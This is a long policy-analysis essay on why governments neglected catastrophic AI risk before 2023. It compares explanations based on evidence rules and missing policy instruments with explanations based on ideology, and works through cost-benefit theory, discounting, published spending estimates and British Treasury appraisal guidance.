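# Evidence rules, missing policy instruments and government inaction on catastrophic AI risk before 2023

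## The question and the two explanations

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) causes deaths, or a loss of human control, on a national or global scale. Well-known scientists and philosophers began to warn of it publicly around 2014. From then until 2023, governments published a great deal about AI, mostly about growth, competitiveness and ethics, but made almost no policy on catastrophic risk.

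There are two competing explanations for government inaction on catastrophic AI risk before 2023. The first is that officials worked under rules about costs and evidence that an unprecedented risk could hardly satisfy, and had no concrete measure to take even if they were worried. The second is that governments had already decided against acting because they trusted markets and innovation or feared falling behind rival countries, and used the missing evidence as an excuse. Better tests and better-designed rules should lead to action on the next unfamiliar risk if the first explanation is right, but governments will mostly ignore them if the second is.

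### Warnings and inaction, 2014 to 2023

The warnings were public. In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking said that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published a book about the danger, *Superintelligence*. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation, recounts both. Governments also heard the argument directly. In October 2015 Bostrom briefed political representatives from around the world at a United Nations side event, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom sets out threats from future technologies at UN meeting* (2015). Slides from UNICRI (2016), the UN crime and justice research institute that helped to organise the event, also list the physicist Max Tegmark as a speaker. In the same slides the institute presented a Centre on AI and Robotics,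 whose job was to raise awareness and inform policymakers.

Governments' own plans had other priorities. In July 2017, China set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that the Obama administration consulted on a federal framework and issued a White House report in 2016, but the Trump administration dropped the effort and concentrated on military AI and cyber-security. The European Union's 2018 strategy combined economic aims with data protection, digital rights and ethical standards.

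Britain is an example of why "almost no policy" is more accurate than "no policy". Boris Johnson, then prime minister, asked the UN General Assembly in 2019 whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators". His government's National AI Strategy of 2021 ended by proposing future work on catastrophic dangers, but little followed. In March 2023, Ritchie and colleagues report, ministers still thought it premature to regulate the large general-purpose models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

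Government policy on catastrophic AI risk changed within months in 2023. In May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In June the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced an international summit on AI safety. By the end of November President Biden had ordered developers to share safety test results with the federal government, 28 countries had signed the Bletchley Declaration on risks from the most capable systems, and Britain had opened an AI Safety Institute. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) treats these events as evidence that fear of losing control had begun to drive state policy. The change was partial, since Sunak still declined to rush into binding rules, but any explanation of the earlier inaction has to account for how quickly policy changed.

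### Three claims about evidence and instruments

The first explanation is really three claims, which come from different places and could be true or false separately.

One explanation concerns cost-benefit appraisal, the official procedure for comparing a proposal's expected costs and benefits in money. The benefit of a rule against catastrophe is the amount by which it lowers the probability of the catastrophe, multiplied by the value of what would be lost. There was no agreed figure for either. The costs would fall soon, on firms that could calculate them. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people who worked on the governance of AI or biotechnology. One of them, a UN specialist in health security, said that when a health ministry asks a treasury for preparedness money, the treasury wants to know the return on the investment. That example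 concerns epidemics, for which past outbreaks at least provide some data for the calculation.

The evidence norm, a different obstacle, is the expectation that government acts only on harms that can be shown with present evidence. An appraisal can use a rough guess as an input, but the norm excludes it. The norm therefore rules out acting on a speculative risk, a risk with no past event of its kind from which to estimate its probability, however large the possible loss. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend the norm, arguing that estimates of catastrophic risk from very advanced AI mean little because there are no past data to calibrate them. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, answer that a clean record is poor evidence about a first disaster. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before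 it exploded in 1986, and those successes helped to make its engineers complacent. They add that a high bar for evidence can perpetuate itself if governments postpone the disclosure rules that would produce the evidence.

The second explanation is that officials lacked a policy instrument, or lever, meaning a specific action a government can take, such as a licence, a reporting duty, a test or an export ban. Nathan and Hyams found that their interviewees had what they call a problem-solving mindset, moving quickly from possible threats to achievable actions. One British research official, asked in the early days of Covid-19 about the dangers of future technology, was soon talking about what the pandemic had taught government about running small, flexible programmes. Someone who thinks this way has little to say about a danger that no lever can address. According to this explanation, usable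 levers for AI, such as legal duties triggered by the amount of computing power used to train a model, arrived only around 2023.

The parts depend on one another, since an appraisal compares options and an official without a policy instrument has no option to appraise. But they call for different remedies. A better estimate of the probability of catastrophe would help with the appraisal but would not change a norm that excludes estimates. A laboratory demonstration that a model can help someone make a weapon might satisfy the norm but leave officials unsure what to require of the company that built the model.

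### How evidence became an official virtue

The demand for evidence in government is older than the argument about AI. The Labour Party (1997) won a British general election on a manifesto that declared "What counts is what works" and contrasted this with "outdated ideology". On 30 March 1999, the minister Jack Cunningham presented Parliament with the Cabinet Office's *Modernising government* (1999), a White Paper, or formal statement of government policy (Hansard, 1999). It committed ministers to policies "shaped by the evidence" and to carefully appraising the benefits of any regulation, its costs and the cumulative burden on business. A department that wanted to impose a new regulatory burden had to submit a Regulatory Impact Assessment, an estimate of the proposal's effects, before ministers decided.

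This programme did not confine government to addressing harms that had already happened. The Cabinet Office wanted policy to look further ahead, complained that the civil service was too risk-averse, and promoted a Foresight Programme to study long-term challenges. Its follow-up report, *Professional Policy Making for the Twenty First Century* (1999), has a chapter on long-term policymaking as well as one on the use of evidence. Someone must therefore have narrowed this doctrine to produce the strict evidence norm that would exclude catastrophic AI risk.

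The British rules also treated restriction and promotion differently from the start. Proposals that burdened business needed an impact assessment, and proposals to spend public money went to the Treasury, which checked affordability and value. So an official who wanted to subsidise AI research faced a budget check, while one who wanted to license AI developers had to justify the regulation in an impact assessment.

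The equivalent landmark in the United States is the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act, which took up many recommendations of a federal commission that reported in 2017. The Social Security Administration's *The President Signs H.R. 4174, Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018* (2019) reports that the Senate passed it by unanimous consent and the House by 356 votes to 17. President Trump signed it on 14 January 2019. Social Science Space's *President Signs Bill on Evidence-Based Policy* (2019) called it a genuinely bipartisan effort, unusual for the time. The Act requires 24 large agencies to appoint evaluation officers and publish plans, called learning agendas, for gathering the evidence they need. The duties listed in *Evidence Plans*, the government's own summary, concern staff, data and planning, and none sets a standard of proof for regulation.

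The Act only weakly supports the idea that law prevented officials from acting on AI, partly because it came more than two years after the White House report. The Act does show how widely American politicians shared the language of evidence, which makes it harder to treat that language as one party's cover for deregulation.

### Kingdon's account of agenda-setting

The claim about instruments rests on a well-known theory by the political scientist John Kingdon. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he asked why the US federal government takes up some problems and ignores others that look just as serious. He described three "streams" that run largely independently of one another. In the problem stream, attention turns to a condition that people now see as the government's business, often after an accident or crisis. In the policy stream, researchers, congressional staff and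 budget officials work over proposals for years. The politics stream consists of elections, interest-group pressure and shifts in the national mood. Policy changes when the three streams meet in a short "window of opportunity". Policy entrepreneurs, as Kingdon called them, keep a favoured solution ready and wait for a problem they can attach it to.

*Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) draws from Kingdon the "partly counter-intuitive" point that attention to a problem may rise and last only when policymakers know a solution already exists. Applied to AI, this point suggests that the lack of a policy instrument could explain why so few officials stayed worried, as well as why those who were worried did nothing.

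The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, collected some of the comments that the White House received in 2016 in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. Among those who had given warnings, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute recommended four "shovel ready" research topics, including how to build a learning system that has no incentive to resist interruption. A government could fund such work, but it could not order a company to comply with it. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, came closer to proposing a rule when it asked government to consider limits on the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings. The safest version of the claim about missing instruments is therefore the modest one that governments could pay for research all along but lacked a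 workable demand to make of developers.

Kingdon's theory is compatible with both explanations. Before a proposal can advance, specialists consider whether it is technically feasible, whether its cost is tolerable and whether it fits the policy community's values. A licensing scheme for AI could fail because nobody could define what needed a licence, or because the department disliked licences. The theory is also loose enough that, after any policy change, it is easy to claim that a policy window had opened. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, count more than 30,000 citations of Kingdon's book and report the complaint that its users do not define or measure the main concepts consistently.

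The events of 2023 are a bad case because all three streams changed within a year, so timing alone cannot show which of them mattered. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, a few weeks after Sunak took office, and during 2023 specialists began to circulate proposals to regulate only the few most powerful models.

### The ideological explanation

The ideological explanation is that beliefs about markets, innovation and national rivalry decided policy, regardless of what evidence or policy instruments were available. Beliefs that are ideological in this sense can still be reasonable. For example, a minister could have good reason to expect large benefits from AI and to worry that early rules would drive companies abroad.

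In its strong form, the explanation is that the demand for evidence was a pretext, and that officials would have found another objection if somebody had met the first. There is precedent for this in the "Deny and Delay Playbook" that Casper and colleagues say industries used over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. They quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence", and set his words beside a 2024 letter in which members of Congress objected to a Californian AI bill's emphasis on "hypothetical risks". The resemblance is uncomfortable, but it does not prove motive. Honest and dishonest requests for evidence use the same words, and the tobacco and oil companies were protecting sales, which is different from an official acting on a belief. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against treating everyone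 who calls for evidence as a single camp.

Under the weak form, officials meant what they said, but ideology had already determined how much evidence was enough and which side had to produce it. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, applied such an uneven standard in its 2016 comments to the White House, which MIRI excerpts. It advised officials to avoid alarming language "in the absence of any quantifiable risk", but praised benefits of advanced AI that were "on the horizon and potentially profound" without holding them to the same test. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes a study of Congress that points the same way. Public attention to AI on social media drew legislators' attention when the subject was the economy, but not when it was ethics. Ethical concerns are not the same as concerns about catastrophe, but the pattern is what one would expect if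 politicians respond mainly to issues they already care about.

Ideology might also explain the lack of policy instruments, if governments that do not want to restrain an industry do not pay people to work out how. Supporters of this view can point to October 2022, when the United States barred China from buying the most advanced computing chips. They can argue that the US government found a way to influence AI once its aim was to stay ahead. Critics can reply that export controls already existed, that the previous administration had used them against Chinese technology firms, and that extending them did not require a view on catastrophic risk.

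Public indifference and expert scepticism also played a part. Nathan and Hyams cite survey evidence suggesting that people did not expect existential risks to come about within 500 years, and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence told the White House that most AI researchers doubted the prospect of superintelligence.

An official's statement that "there is no evidence" is consistent with every version of the two explanations, so they have to be tested against behaviour. Two of the comparisons below need care. Governments of left and right may share a fear of foreign rivals, and if so, similar conduct does not rule out ideology as a cause. A lower standard for promoting AI may also come from written procedure, as in the British rules of 1999, without any official choosing to favour AI at the time.

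| What to look at | If evidence rules and missing instruments decided | If ideology decided, weak form | If ideology decided, strong form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other speculative risks | Officials neglect them too, unless a cheap and obvious instrument is at hand | Officials ask for more proof when the remedy would restrain a favoured industry | Officials act when no favoured industry or national contest is at stake, even on thin evidence |
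| Governments of different ideology | They behave much alike while they face the same gaps in evidence and instruments | They are all slow, but those more comfortable with regulation accept less proof and move sooner | They diverge early, and policy turns when the party in power changes |
| The arrival of instruments | Action follows soon and survives a change of government | Governments adopt light measures, such as testing and reporting, and resist binding limits | Governments ignore the instruments, repeal them or use them only against rivals |
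| Proof required for promoting AI | Promotion has to meet the same standard as regulation | Promotion meets a lower standard, partly through written rules that officials apply in good faith | Promotion needs no proof, while each answer to a demand for proof of danger brings a new demand |

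## Theory: what cost-benefit analysis says about a catastrophe of unknown probability

Cost-benefit analysis can put a price on a small reduction in the probability of an enormous disaster. The formula multiplies three numbers:

*expected benefit = risk reduction × loss × discount factor*

Risk reduction here means how much the probability of the catastrophe falls. The discount factor scales down benefits that arrive later. For a yearly discount rate r and a delay of t years, it equals 1/(1 + r)^t, so at 3 percent a benefit 30 years away counts for about 41 percent of its full value.

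Officials can look up a discount rate and a value for human life, but nobody publishes an estimate of how much a proposed AI rule would reduce risk. Most of the theoretical argument is about whether an appraisal can work without that estimate or use a guess.

### A worked example

The current figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) is $14.2 million for each "statistical life". The figure scales up what people will pay to avoid small risks, and is not the sum a person would accept in exchange for dying. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,420 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death.

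Suppose a catastrophe would kill everyone in the United States, about 340 million people. At $14.2 million per life, the loss would be about $4.83 quadrillion. A programme that lowered the probability of the catastrophe by one in a million would then be worth about $4.83 billion. That comes to $14.20 per American, so the figure is less extreme than it looks. The estimate leaves out everyone abroad, all future generations and all property.

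If the catastrophe lies 30 years off, the benefit shrinks, and a $1 billion programme has to achieve more to cover its cost:

| Discount rate | Value today of a one-in-a-million risk reduction | Risk reduction at which a $1 billion programme breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4.83 billion | 1 in 4.8 million |
| 2 percent | $2.67 billion | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 3 percent | $1.99 billion | 1 in 2.0 million |
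| 7 percent | $0.63 billion | 1 in 630,000 |

American agencies have used discount rates between about 2 and 7 percent, and even the highest cuts the benefit by a factor of less than eight. The table somewhat exaggerates the effect of discounting, because it holds the value of a life constant for 30 years, while the department raises that value as real incomes grow.

Disagreement about the risk reduction can matter far more. If three advisers think a programme would lower the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 10,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 100 million, their estimates make it worth $483 billion, $4.83 billion and $48 million respectively, before discounting. An official who trusts the three equally would follow the textbook procedure and take the average, which is $163 billion. Nearly all of that comes from the most optimistic adviser's estimate.

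The break-even column avoids part of this problem. An official can calculate how much good a programme would have to do to justify its cost, then judge whether that much is believable. Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, used a similar calculation in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). He divided a government's spending on preventing a disaster by the loss the disaster would cause, which gives the probability at which that spending would be about right. If the implied probability looks absurdly low, the government is probably spending too little. Posner's calculation is a useful check on complacency, but it assumes that more money would buy more safety. A government that values its citizens' lives may still spend nothing because it knows of nothing useful to buy.

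### When a measure might do harm

The break-even calculation also assumes that a programme reduces the risk, which is hard to know with AI. A licensing rule in one country might move development to a less careful country, or research meant to make a system safer might make a dangerous system easier to sell.

Suppose a measure has a 55 percent chance of lowering the probability of catastrophe by one in a million and a 45 percent chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected risk reduction is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 in a million, so the expected benefit before discounting is $483 million, compared with $4.83 billion if the measure were certain to help. A $1 billion programme would then fail a cost-benefit test, even though it is more likely to help than to harm. If the odds were even, the expected benefit would be zero, however large the loss from a catastrophe.

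This is a strong argument for finding out more, though it may look like one for doing nothing. Suppose research could settle whether the measure helps or harms before anyone adopted it. There would be a 55 percent chance of learning that it helps, in which case the government would spend $1 billion for a benefit of $4.83 billion, and a 45 percent chance of learning that it harms, in which case the government would save its money. The expected gain is about $2.1 billion, so the government should be willing to pay up to that much for the research. Real research rarely gives such clear answers, and partial answers would be worth something only if the government were prepared to act on them.

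### Arguments from the size of the loss

Some scholars have asked whether a large enough loss could make the probability unimportant. Posner observed that low and often unknown probabilities "baffle efforts at responding rationally" to catastrophes. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman took up this remark and tried to derive a rational response from the standard theory of choice under risk. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he proved what he called the dismal theorem. Under certain conditions, the expected value of a little extra consumption in the future is infinite, because people might have almost nothing by then.

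The proof starts from how people learn about danger. Let C be future consumption per person, with today's level set to 1, and suppose that its logarithm follows a bell curve. If researchers knew how wide the curve was, extreme collapses would be so improbable that they would barely affect the average. But researchers have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations, which can never rule out a much wider curve. Averaging over the possible widths gives a distribution with "fat tails", in which the probability of a collapse shrinks only as a power of its size.

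The value of extra consumption rises as people become poorer. In the usual model it is proportional to C^−η, where C is consumption and η measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, a value that Weitzman considered plausible, an extra loaf of bread is worth four times as much to people with half of today's consumption and 10,000 times as much to people with a hundredth of it. As the logarithm of consumption falls, the value of extra consumption rises exponentially, while the probability of such low consumption falls only polynomially. The average value of extra consumption therefore has no upper limit.

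The theorem therefore holds only if the scale of damage is uncertain, there is no prior limit on it, and the utility function (the rule that converts consumption into wellbeing) keeps people averse to risk however poor they get. Weitzman removed the infinity by putting a floor under consumption, which he tied to the value of a statistical life. If a life is worth 100 times a year's consumption and η is 2, the floor is about 1 percent of today's consumption. If the value is 1,000 times, which might stand for the value of civilisation as a whole, the floor drops to about a tenth of a percent. The answer is then finite but depends heavily on a number that nobody knows how to measure.

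William Nordhaus, the Yale economist who pioneered the economics of climate change, objected to the theorem's conditions and its relevance. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) he concluded that the conditions do not hold for a wide range of uncertain situations. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) he gave a simplified version to show why. Let α be the degree of risk aversion and let the probability density of very low consumption c be proportional to c^k, so that a smaller k means a fatter tail. Expected utility is finite only if k + 2 − α is greater than zero, so a fat tail alone does not make the expected loss infinite. With α = 2.5 and k = 1.5 the expected loss is finite, while with α = 3.5 and k = 1 it is infinite.

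Nordhaus also thought the utility function had absurd consequences. If consumption near zero is infinitely bad, a society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision is one in 10 followed by a million zeros. In practice, societies accept tiny risks when preventing them would be ruinously expensive.

Weitzman (2009) had already answered Nordhaus's first critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*. He wrote that his main ideas did not depend on the particular mathematics, and pointed out that Nordhaus used the same family of utility functions in his own climate models. If such a function gives extreme results when the worst outcomes are included, then the moderate results of the standard models depend on how they treat those outcomes. This is a fair reply about the fragility of climate models, and it also implies that leaving a catastrophe out of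 an appraisal is not a neutral choice.

But another of Nordhaus's objections matters more for AI. The theorem contains no policies, so a very large expected loss does not show that any available measure would reduce it. He noted that if the worst asteroids are unstoppable, they should have no influence on asteroid policy, however terrible they are. A policy's expected benefit is the loss multiplied by the reduction in risk, so a policy that doesn't reduce the risk has zero expected benefit for any finite loss.

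The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who later ran the White House office that reviews regulations, gave the worst case a more limited role in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007). He considered the maximin rule, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule would forbid almost anything if applied everywhere, since almost anything could end in disaster. Sunstein thought it could be reasonable where nobody can assign probabilities, the worst outcome is catastrophic, and avoiding that outcome does not require giving up too much or create comparable dangers. Funding AI safety research fits this description fairly well. A ban on advanced AI fits it much less well, because it would give up large benefits and might leave the field to less careful developers. An official who uses the maximin rule does not have to estimate probabilities, but still needs an option that makes the worst outcome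 less bad.

### Estimates of how much governments should spend

Other authors have accepted rough probabilities and done the calculation. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies far more spending than governments undertake, even if future generations count for nothing. They wanted to avoid the argument, common among longtermists (people especially concerned with the distant future), that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because it would prevent so many future lives. A government that accepted this argument might have to impose extreme sacrifices on its present citizens for tiny risk reductions, which voters would not accept.

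Shulman and Thornley consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, and count only events that kill at least 5 billion people. They start from estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the risk over a century at about 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. From these they calculate that an average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within a decade, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

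They then propose a set of measures that includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect the measures to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and assume they would lower the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by 0.1 percentage points. That would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the official range at the time, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounted at 7 percent a year from the end of the decade, the benefit is $646 billion, which is still more than the cost.

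The values for life and time are deliberately cautious, so the conclusion depends on the assumed 0.1-point reduction in risk. With the other assumptions unchanged, the measures break even at about 0.06 points, or 1 in 1,600. Shulman and Thornley say that a full defence of their figure would need more space, and instead ask the reader to imagine a large set of worlds that represents everything uncertain about this one. They think it plausible that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one world in a thousand. They call this "a low bar", which it may be, but they assert the figure rather than derive it.

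Their case is also much stronger for pandemics than for AI. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, so the baseline risk is about 1 percent a year, and the proposed measures would have to remove only a fifth of it. Shulman and Thornley point out that this argument does not depend on forecasting an unprecedented event. They have no equivalent argument for AI, which accounts for at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in spending they itemise. On their assumptions, the AI spending would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. The AI measures they list are research on safety and governance. They do not assess licensing or any other restriction on developers.

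The Stanford economist Charles Jones reached even larger numbers for AI alone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He notes that the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of a year's output in response to Covid-19, which killed about 0.3 percent of its population. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that high. Jones admits there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount to give up, and he builds a model to find out what would be.

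In the model, a person divides income between consumption and spending that lowers a one-time risk of extinction. At the best level of spending,

*s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life*

where s is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk. Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. With an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1 percent and a remaining life worth 180 years of consumption, the right-hand side is 1.8 percent. Jones's full model, in which spending can remove at most half of a 1 percent risk, gives a much higher answer of 15.8 percent of national output every year for a decade. Like Shulman and Thornley, he places no value on future generations in this calculation.

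Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of output, but it was zero in 33 percent of the runs, where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. In his main case, the best amount falls from 15.8 percent to zero if spending is five times less effective. Jones had no data on effectiveness, so he let it vary evenly across almost its whole possible range. Because the answer depends so heavily on a quantity he had to assume, his results show that large spending can be justified on ordinary economic assumptions, but not that it was justified in any particular year.

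### Large projects, small projects and the cost of delay

Numbers as large as Jones's raise a further problem. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) showed that governments cannot appraise large projects against different catastrophes one at a time. In its simplest example, two disasters will each halve consumption unless society prevents them. Preventing either one costs 35 percent of consumption, now and later. Each project passes on its own, because people would give up as much as 40 percent of their consumption to prevent one disaster while the other still threatens.

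Yet society should prevent only one of them. On Martin and Pindyck's scale, where numbers closer to zero are better, welfare is −5 if society prevents neither disaster, −4.73 if it prevents both and −4.62 if it prevents just one. After giving up 35 percent of their consumption to prevent the first disaster, people feel the next sacrifice more sharply. For the same reason, they would give up only 60 percent of consumption to prevent both disasters, less than twice the 40 percent they would give up to prevent one. In an example with three catastrophes, the best policy is to prevent all but the one with the highest benefit relative to its cost.

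This difficulty is serious for a proposal to spend 15.8 percent of national output on AI while pandemics and nuclear weapons remain, but minor for the measures that Shulman and Thornley propose, which would cost about 0.14 percent of American output a year. Martin and Pindyck confirm that the ordinary rule still works for projects that are small relative to the economy, provided there are not too many of them. By their argument, an official could have appraised a $1 billion programme on AI in the usual way.

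Restrictions on AI could also cause large losses that spending on research does not. In an earlier model, "The AI Dilemma", Jones supposed that AI would raise economic growth to 10 percent a year but carry a one-time risk of killing everyone, and asked how much risk people should accept. He found, to his surprise, that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also reduced mortality. A rule that delayed such an AI would mean more deaths as well as lost income. A commentary on the model, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, adds the possibility of growth without advanced AI, which weakens the case for accepting a high risk. The same method can therefore support heavy spending on safety, rapid development, or possibly both.

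### The dispute over AI risk probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor, who defend the evidence norm, reject the probability estimates used in all these calculations. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. The second is to derive the probability from a trusted theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts to the frequency of large ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and its governance. The third is personal judgement, which they describe as guesswork that looks more rigorous because it is expressed as a number.

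Their main evidence is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in late 2022, in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent. The median among "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting other events, was 0.38 percent. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 percent or more, at least a hundred times what the most sceptical quarter of superforecasters said.

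Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record on other questions is weak evidence that their estimates of very small probabilities are accurate, because scoring systems barely penalize exaggerating them. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1 percent. With a common scoring method, telling the two apart would take something like a hundred million forecasts. They also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people could accept, and that somebody else's hunch does not provide one.

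Shulman and Thornley reply to such doubts that the estimates often need only exceed some low value, and the break-even calculation shows when that reply works. The next table shows what share of the total risk each of two policies would have to remove to cover its cost, using the loss of $4.83 quadrillion and no discounting. The first is a $1 billion programme, and the second is a restriction that costs 1 percent of American output every year for a decade, about $2.9 trillion in total.

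| Total risk of catastrophe | Share the $1 billion programme must remove | Share the $2.9 trillion restriction must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent (median AI expert) | 1 part in 145,000 | 2 percent |
| 0.38 percent (median superforecaster) | 1 part in 18,000 | 16 percent |
| 0.01 percent | 1 part in 480 | Cannot break even |
| 1 in a million | About a fifth | Cannot break even |

The disagreement between AI experts and superforecasters hardly affects the case for the cheap programme. Even an official who thought both groups had exaggerated the risk many times over could reasonably support it, given some confidence that it would do more good than harm. The disagreement is decisive for the expensive restriction, which would have to remove 2 percent of the risk to be worthwhile on the experts' estimate, but 16 percent on the superforecasters'. On more sceptical estimates, even removing the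 whole risk would not justify it. The unreliability of the probabilities is therefore a strong objection to costly limits on AI, but not to modest spending. Narayanan and Kapoor more or less accept this. They favour policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk turned out to be negligible, and mainly criticise restrictions on AI development.

Narayanan and Kapoor go further and say that such restrictions would probably increase the risk. One reader of the essay replied that uncertainty applies in both directions. If nobody can estimate the probability of catastrophe, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restricting AI would raise it. The reply is right on this point. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to limit freedom, which is a defensible political principle, but it is not evidence about whether a restriction would raise or lower the risk.

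### Missing estimates and the case for inaction

Cost-benefit analysis gives no general reason why governments should have ignored catastrophic AI risk before 2023. Shulman and Thornley put spending on reducing the risk of a global catastrophe from AI at less than $100 million a year. An extra $100 million would have paid for itself, before discounting, if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 48 million. Many advocates were unsure which measures would help, but that uncertainty strengthens the case for research.

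Cost-benefit analysis fails when an official has to appraise a specific rule and nobody can estimate its effect. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay explained why that estimate is unusually hard to make for AI. An astronomer can calculate the danger from an asteroid if nobody acts, then subtract the effect of a mission to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because companies already try to make their systems controllable as part of making a product that people will buy. An official proposing a licence in 2018 would have had to estimate how much safety it added to whatever the companies were going to do anyway, for systems that did not yet exist.

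The theory therefore supports the view that evidence rules and missing policy instruments explain why governments did not impose licences and other restrictions, but gives little support to that explanation for their neglect of research. Officials must also use their own judgment about how to count an unknown benefit. Leaving it out of an appraisal treats it as zero, which is as much a guess as putting the probability of catastrophe at one in a million. Officials may have left it out because they were following written guidance, or because they already preferred not to regulate the industry.

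## Rulebooks: what appraisal guidance and risk registers let officials count

An official who wanted government to act on catastrophic AI risk before 2023 faced two kinds of written rules. Appraisal guidance set out how to weigh a proposal's costs and benefits, and in Britain a national risk assessment also determined which emergencies departments planned for. Most of these rules made it harder for officials to count a speculative risk but did not prevent it, so they explain less of the inaction than a prohibition would have.

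### The Green Book and its allowance for catastrophe

The Green Book is the British Treasury's manual for appraising government proposals. Departments must follow it for significant public spending and should also use it for regulations. Its standard discount rate stayed at 3.5 percent from 2003 until 2026, according to York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) explains where the number came from:

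*discount rate = δ + L + μg = 0.5% + 1.0% + (1.0 × 2.0%) = 3.5%*

Here δ is the preference for having something now rather than later. The last term reflects the expectation that people will be richer in future, so an extra pound will be worth less to them. In that term, g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and μ is how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. L is an allowance for catastrophic risk, meaning "unpredictable risks that are not normally included in appraisal", such as a natural disaster unconnected to the project. The 2003 edition had defined L as the chance of an event, such as a major war, that would eliminate or radically alter the returns from all government projects.

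This makes sense for an ordinary project. If a war might destroy a railway, planners should count the railway's later benefits a little less. But it doesn't make sense for a project meant to prevent the war. L is the same for every proposal, so the calculation discounts future benefits for the risk of catastrophe by the same rate even when a policy would reduce that risk.

The number is also strange if taken literally. A 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year compounds to 26 percent over 30 years and 63 percent over a century. If the Treasury had believed this, prevention would have been one of its most urgent jobs. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of the economics of climate change, which the Treasury had commissioned, used 0.1 percent a year, or about 10 percent over a century.

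Still, L weakened the case for acting on AI only modestly. Officials could count avoided deaths among the benefits of a safety measure, and L only made those benefits shrink faster with time. At 3.5 percent, a benefit 30 years away counts for 36 percent of its full value, and without L it would count for 48 percent. The Green Book discounts effects on life and health at a lower rate of 1.5 percent, on the grounds that a year of life does not lose its value as people get richer. At that rate, a life saved in 30 years counts for 64 percent of a life saved today. The effect of discounting is small compared with that of disagreements about risk reduction, which can change the answer by a factor of thousands.

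Other parts of the manual were more of an obstacle. HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)*, like earlier editions, requires a proposal's objectives to be specific, measurable, achievable, realistic and time-limited, and officials must drop any option that does not meet those objectives before the detailed comparison. "Lower the probability that AI causes a catastrophe" is not measurable. An official could choose a measurable objective instead, such as the number of safety researchers trained, but would then have to explain how more researchers would make a catastrophe less likely. Under the same guidance, officials should also reduce their estimates of benefits, because appraisals are usually too optimistic.

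The manual has long allowed for missing numbers. Officials should value benefits in money where they can, but may describe the rest in words. If they cannot put a money value on the main benefit, they can compare different ways of achieving it on cost alone. They also calculate "switching values", which show how far an assumption would have to change before the proposal stopped being good value. This is the same as the break-even calculation, and it would have suited a small AI safety programme well.

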